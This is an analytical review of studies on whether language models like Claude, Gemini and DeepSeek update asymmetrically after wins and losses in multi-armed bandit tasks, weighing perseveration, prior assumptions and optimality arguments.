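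Language models may also compare the two payouts, which none of these learning rules takes into account. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave four language models five tasks in which they saw the payouts of every machine on offer. The models then chose between new pairings of the same machines. In four of the five tasks, they were biased towards machines that had usually paid more than their original partners, even though some of these paid less than the machines they were now paired with. The bias was stronger when the prompt stated which machine had paid more. Simple learning models that included such comparisons described the choices well. Adding a similar comparison term to the learning rules here would show how much of Claude's pattern remains after accounting for these comparisons.

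### When someone else chooses

In 2020 experiments by Chambon's team, about a hundred people chose freely on some trials and had to make a choice set by the experimenters on others. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary by the École normale supérieure in Paris, reports that participants gave more weight to good outcomes than bad ones after free choices but weighted both equally after imposed ones. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in the online post *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, the bias was the same whether rewards were frequent or rare and did not depend on whether choosing required a movement.

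Schubert and colleagues tested this on Claude with twelve casinos where it saw only the payout of the machine played. In six, Claude made all 40 choices. In the other six, it made 40 choices, and the prompt reported 40 other visits on which "someone else" had played. The other player used both machines equally often, and those payouts did not count towards Claude's total. Claude still learned from them, and its final regret was 0.02 in the casinos with another player and 0.07 in those without. People in the matching human experiment also ended at 0.07.

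For its own choices, Claude's learning rate was 0.36 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones. The asymmetry is clear but much smaller than in the first task, where the rate for good outcomes was 0.86, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the set-up. For the other player's choices, a model with a single learning rate did better than one with separate rates for good and bad outcomes, with an average posterior probability of 0.78. The researchers concluded that the asymmetry disappears when Claude is not the one choosing.

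That conclusion is too strong, because a preference for one rate means only that the analysis detected no asymmetry. The score penalises each extra parameter by an amount that grows with the number of choices, N. If a second rate for the other player's outcomes did not improve the fit at all, the simpler model would have a posterior probability of √N / (1 + √N). Claude made 240 choices of its own in the six shared casinos of each run, so that probability would be 0.94. A learner with equal rates would average slightly less, roughly 0.9, because an extra parameter always fits some noise. The actual value, 0.78, is weaker support for a single rate than one would expect from such a learner.

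The data are also less informative about the other player's visits, because Claude made no choices there and the researchers had to use its later choices to infer how it learned from those outcomes. They could miss a modest asymmetry like the human average of 0.36 and 0.22. To support a claim of symmetry, they would need to report both rates for the other player's outcomes and show that any plausible difference between them is small. To show that agency matters, they would need to test directly whether the asymmetry is larger for Claude's own choices, since finding it in one condition and not in the other doesn't establish that the conditions differ.

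Even a clear difference might have causes other than agency. The human participants made the imposed choices themselves, whereas Claude read about another player and did not receive that player's winnings. A prompt in which Claude is told which machine to play and keeps the payout would be closer to the human experiment. A habit of repeating one's own choices could also make updating look asymmetric for those choices alone. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) examines this problem in the human data.

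## Whether the asymmetry lies in learning, and whether it is rational

Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of the rewards they brought. People repeat their choices more often than the rewards would predict, and Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, name asymmetric updating and gradual perseveration as two processes that could explain this. Claude-1.2's fitted learning rates are good evidence of asymmetric learning only if perseveration can't account for them.

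### Ignoring a loss or repeating a choice

Both processes make a player more likely to stay with a machine after a loss, so they are hard to tell apart. In the earlier example of a win followed by a loss, a player with Claude's rates of 0.86 and 0.08 had a 71% chance of picking the same machine again, compared with 42% for a player with both rates at 0.5. Giving the second player a habit, by adding 1.2 to β × V for the machine played last, also raises that player's probability to 71%.

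This habit of repeating choices could also produce the other two patterns. When the prompt shows both payouts, a bad result for the chosen machine and a good result for the other one are both reasons to switch. A player who keeps repeating choices seems to discount both, which looks like confirmation bias. The third pattern would follow if the habit applied only to the player's own choices.

Schubert and colleagues compared models with different numbers of learning rates, but none had a term for repetition. If Claude had a habit of repeating choices, it could only show up in the fitted learning rates and β. They acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern, but add that experiments on people had not yet supported the rival interpretations. Binz and Schulz had already noticed GPT-3 repeating options without a good reason, which gave some grounds for suspecting such a habit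 in language models. Claude's regret fell as it played, so it can't have been merely repeating itself, but it could still have combined a habit of repetition with even-handed learning.

In research on people, the usual remedy is a hybrid model. It has two learning rates and a choice trace, a running record of how often the player has recently picked each machine. Both the values and the traces affect the next choice. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, showed that this remedy is unreliable. They fitted a model that learns evenly and perseverates to each participant's choices in ten published experiments. They then simulated 1,001 new sets of choices from each fit and fitted the hybrid model to those. The hybrid fits showed a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated players had none.

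One cause of the false bias was a fitting method that assumes in advance that perseveration is weak. Another was too little data. In one design, the bias took about 7,000 trials to disappear, but these experiments usually have 200 to 400.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues then used the false bias as a baseline and tested whether real participants showed more bias than that. They did in five of the ten experiments when the bias was measured as the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when that difference was divided by the sum of the rates. The bias remained significant across all ten experiments combined, so people probably do learn asymmetrically, but the difference between the rates is only about 0.1.

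The ten experiments include the three that Schubert and colleagues adapted for Claude. The experiment behind the first task passed on both measures. The experiment with both payouts passed only on the plain difference, and the experiment with another player's choices passed only on the divided difference. Claude's difference of 0.78 in the first task is much larger than is typical of people, but a strong habit of repeating choices could produce a large difference in a fit that has no repetition term. Running the same test on Claude's choices would show how large a difference such a habit could produce.

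Vidal-Perez and colleagues also designed a task that tests for the bias without relying on fitted learning rates. Two machines pay 2 points on average and two pay 1 point, and in each pair one machine's payouts vary more than the other's. Players first choose between a high-paying and a low-paying machine and see both payouts. Later they choose between machines with the same average, without feedback. Someone with a confirmation bias will have overweighted the best payouts of the machines they usually chose and the worst payouts of those they usually rejected. They should therefore prefer the more variable of the two good machines and the steadier of the two poor ones. A player who learns equally from all payouts but tends to repeat past choices should have no preference, and one who simply likes risk should prefer the more variable machine both times. This experiment would be easy to run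 on a language model.

### Starting values and falling learning rates

Fitting the learning rates also requires an assumption about what the player expected before the first visit. Schubert and colleagues set this to the average reward, which is 0.25 dollars in the first task. Suppose a player instead expects nothing from either machine and has a rate of 0.3 for both wins and losses. A first win raises the expected reward for the chosen machine to 0.15, while a first loss changes nothing because the player already expected nothing. A model that starts both machines at 0.25 can reproduce the resulting differences in expected reward between the machines only with a rate of 0.6 for wins and zero for losses, so the player would look extremely optimistic. A player who expected to win every time would look pessimistic for the same reason.

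The error shrinks once the player has tried both machines many times. It can last if the player rarely leaves one machine, because the other then keeps its starting value. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked GPT-3 what it expected before each casino. Asking Claude the same question would have given the fits a better starting point.

Fixed learning rates are another questionable assumption. Consider an ideal Bayesian player who begins by treating every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n plays of a machine, its estimate of the win probability is:

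estimate = (wins + 1) / (n + 2)

One win and one loss leave the estimate at 0.5, in either order. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, this player has the same learning rate for good and bad news, but the rate falls from 1/3 on the first play to 1/4 on the second and 1/5 on the third. *Bias or Optimality?* found that learning rates that are equal for good and bad news but decrease over time can produce the same patterns of behaviour as a confirmation bias. For example, after eight wins in ten plays on a machine, the estimate is 0.75, and another loss lowers it only to 0.69. A model with fixed rates can't account for the effect of the ten earlier plays, so fitting it to the player's choices may give a low learning rate for losses instead.

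Researchers disagree about how much of the human bias falling learning rates explain. Cecchi and Palminteri fitted models to six datasets and argued that biases remain after accounting for falling rates. Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, objects that they applied a formula for constant payouts to tasks in which the payouts changed, and that rejecting one form of decline doesn't rule out others. Godara argues that researchers should allow for falling rates before they infer a bias, but doesn't claim that falling rates describe people best. Schubert and colleagues assumed that Claude's learning rates were fixed.

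### Newer models after wins and losses

Two studies from 2026 report similar behaviour in newer models. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a choice between two planets that each yielded gold a quarter of the time. At a temperature of zero, the models switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. In at least 90% of runs, they chose the same planet at least four times out of five.

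Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate, so they did not test for asymmetry. They explain the behaviour by slow learning and a very high β, which reached the maximum of 5 allowed in their fit. If they coded a success as 1, even this maximum seems too low to explain the behaviour. A planet that succeeds a quarter of the time would have a value of about 0.25, and a player with a β of 5 would choose it over an untried planet with a value of zero only 78% of the time. Two of the language models stayed with the same planet after 97% of failures. The learning model therefore seems incomplete, and Wang and colleagues propose adding perseveration.

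In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026), the same researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two options. One option won 80% of the time and the other 20%. These odds later swapped, sometimes after a phase in which both options won half the time. The prompt included a warning that the odds might change. Each run had 250 trials, and the model won or lost 100 coins on each trial.

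All three models stayed after more than 93% of wins, but they differed much more after losses. The table gives the results for phases in a fixed order, with the learning rate for wins before the one for losses.

| Player | Switches after a loss | Rates in the basic fit | Rates in the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 0.42 and 0.03 | 0.47 and 0.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.37 and 0.14 |
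| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.26 and 0.08 |
| People | 50% | 0.94 and 0.76 | 0.98 and 0.50 |

A model can respond differently to wins and losses even if it learns equally from both. In the basic fit, Gemini's learning rates for the two were equal, but it switched after a loss only half as often as people did. Its fitted β of 7.4 means that it strongly favours the option with the higher value. Suppose its chosen option has a value of 0.6 and the other −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. A loss lowers the chosen option to 0.18, which is still well above the other, so Gemini has about a 95% chance of choosing it again.

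However, the second fit gives Gemini unequal learning rates for the same choices. This fit assumes that a win for the chosen option also lowers the value of the other one, and that a loss raises it. Such a link is plausible, since Hayes and colleagues found in 2024 that language models judge a machine partly by comparison with its partner. Whether Gemini learns asymmetrically depends on which learning model is used, and Wang and colleagues report no scores to show which fits better. They warn against treating the parameters as literal psychological quantities, and note that a habit of repeating actions could also affect them.

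DeepSeek's learning rate for losses is close to zero in both fits, which makes DeepSeek the clearest candidate for a real asymmetry, but a model that mostly repeats its previous choice would give the same result. After a reversal, DeepSeek kept choosing the formerly better option for about 20 trials on average, against 7 for the other two models. It won 84 trials per run, fewer than the 125 that random choices would win. The design explains part of this shortfall. A phase ended as soon as the player was mostly choosing the better option, and otherwise ran for 16 trials, so a player who never switched would get short phases when its option was better and long ones when it was worse.

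### Prediction errors inside Llama 3

Schubert and colleagues proposed examining a model's neurons to settle the question. If some neurons track negative prediction errors, disabling them should make the model more optimistic. Swapping their activity with that of neurons that track positive errors should make it pessimistic.

Schulz's group later took a step in this direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice led to one of two states, and the second earned points. The prediction error in such a game includes the value of the state the player reaches as well as any points earned, so it can be positive after the first choice, before the player has earned any points in that round.

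They then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses this activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a standard learning model. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points, and its choices became less like the learning model's. Disabling the feature least related to prediction errors did not make the choices less like the learning model's.

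This is better evidence than fitted choices can give, because it shows that Llama uses something like a prediction error. But it doesn't show whether Llama learns more from good news. Demircan and colleagues disabled the whole feature and report no experiment that disabled positive and negative errors separately. Their learning model also had only one learning rate. These autoencoders' features can't go below zero, so a feature could respond only to good news and still correlate well with prediction errors overall.

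Demircan and colleagues also tested a model in which Llama repeats the actions it has taken most often in each state. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, it scored 5,745, against 2,729 for the learning model, and did worse than chance. Pure repetition is therefore a poor account of Llama's play in this game. The comparison doesn't rule out a mixture of learning and repetition, and the authors suggest adding a preference for repetition to the learning model. It is odd that the repetition model did worse than chance. It probably couldn't adjust the strength of the habit, because setting that strength to zero would have matched chance.

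### The argument from trained agents

Even if Claude does learn asymmetrically, this might be a sensible way to play. Schubert and colleagues argue for this in three steps:

1. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network's weights on many reward-learning tasks, produces agents that play new tasks of the same kind almost optimally.
2. Agents trained this way show the same three patterns as Claude and people.
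3. Asymmetric updating is therefore rational in these tasks, and may not be a bias after all.

The agents were small transformers, the type of network that language models use. In each of 5,000 training episodes, they played machines whose win probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At every step an agent received its last choice and reward, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase future rewards. The researchers then froze the weights and ran the three casino tasks. The agents had lower regret than both Claude and people in all three. In the first task, the model with two learning rates had a posterior probability of 0.97. For outcomes of another player's choices, a single rate was again the better description, with a probability of 0.85.

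The evidence that these agents are nearly optimal is indirect. Schubert and colleagues cite theoretical work on this kind of training and show that the agents beat people and Claude, but they don't compare the agents with the best possible play. That comparison is feasible for a casino with two machines and 24 visits, because only the numbers of wins and losses on each machine matter, and a computer can quickly work through the roughly 20,000 combinations.

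The training also gave less weight to later rewards, multiplying the weight by 0.8 for each step of delay, so a reward five steps ahead counted about a third as much as an immediate one. In the first task, the agent moved at random among four casinos, so what it learned about a machine was usually useful only several steps later. Such training may lead an agent to explore less and settle on a machine sooner than a player who wants the highest total would.

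The inference from optimal play to asymmetric updating is the weakest part of the argument. In these tasks, an optimal player can base its choices on the Bayesian estimate given above, which weights wins and losses equally. So the closer the agents are to optimal, the less reason there is to think they update their beliefs asymmetrically. Their fitted rates may instead reflect learning that slows down as evidence accumulates. The other player's visits may need only a single rate because they were split equally between the machines whatever they paid, whereas an agent's own visits depend on earlier results. Fitting the same models to the choices of an exact Bayesian player would show how much asymmetry the method finds when beliefs are updated symmetrically.

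Another test is to ask a language model to estimate each machine's average payout after each visit. A learner with Claude's learning rates should greatly overestimate the payout of a machine that rarely pays out. A learner that learns equally from good and bad outcomes but tends to repeat its choices should give roughly accurate estimates. Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench can't replace this test because it scores only consistency.

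### When optimism pays

There is an older argument that asymmetric learning can earn more, even though it distorts beliefs. Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and call the learning rates for good and bad news a and b. The value stops drifting when the average upward change, p × a × (1 − V), equals the average downward change, (1 − p) × b × V. Solving for V gives:

V = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

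The next table applies this formula to Claude's rates from the first task and to the same rates reversed.

| Win probabilities of the two machines | True difference | Difference with 0.86 and 0.08 | Difference with 0.08 and 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

An optimist easily tells two poor machines apart but sees two good ones as nearly equal, while a pessimist does the reverse. Cazé and van der Meer explained this advantage in 2013. Schubert and colleagues also cite simulations from 2022 in which optimism was best when rewards were rare and pessimism was best when they were common.

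These results don't show that Claude's optimism was rational in the first task. There, the choice of machine affected regret only in casinos where one machine won 25% of the time and the other 75%. Claude's learning rates make those two machines look much closer in value than they are, and swapping the rates would have the same effect. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer optimism to pessimism in that task, though it describes only long-run averages and ignores random fluctuations.

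Confirmation bias is easier to defend when players see both payouts, because it raises the value of the chosen machine and lowers that of the other. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites a decade of research suggesting that the bias can help individuals. The formula shows why its strength matters. A player might choose between machines that win 60% and 90% of the time, with learning rates of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.2 for disconfirming ones. If the player has settled on the better machine, its value is 0.93 and the worse one's is 0.50, further apart than the true probabilities. If the player has settled on the worse machine, its value is 0.69 and the better one's is 0.86, so the player can still notice the mistake. With rates of 0.86 and 0.08, the worse machine's value would be 0.94 and the better one's 0.46, and the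 player would probably never switch.

Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models also update asymmetrically when doing so lowers their rewards. Their second and third tasks could help answer this, because they mixed poor and rich casinos with the same win probabilities as in the table above. A learner that adapts its learning rates to the task should be optimistic in the poor casinos and pessimistic in the rich ones when it sees only the chosen machine's payout. The published fits, however, use the same rates for both kinds of casino.
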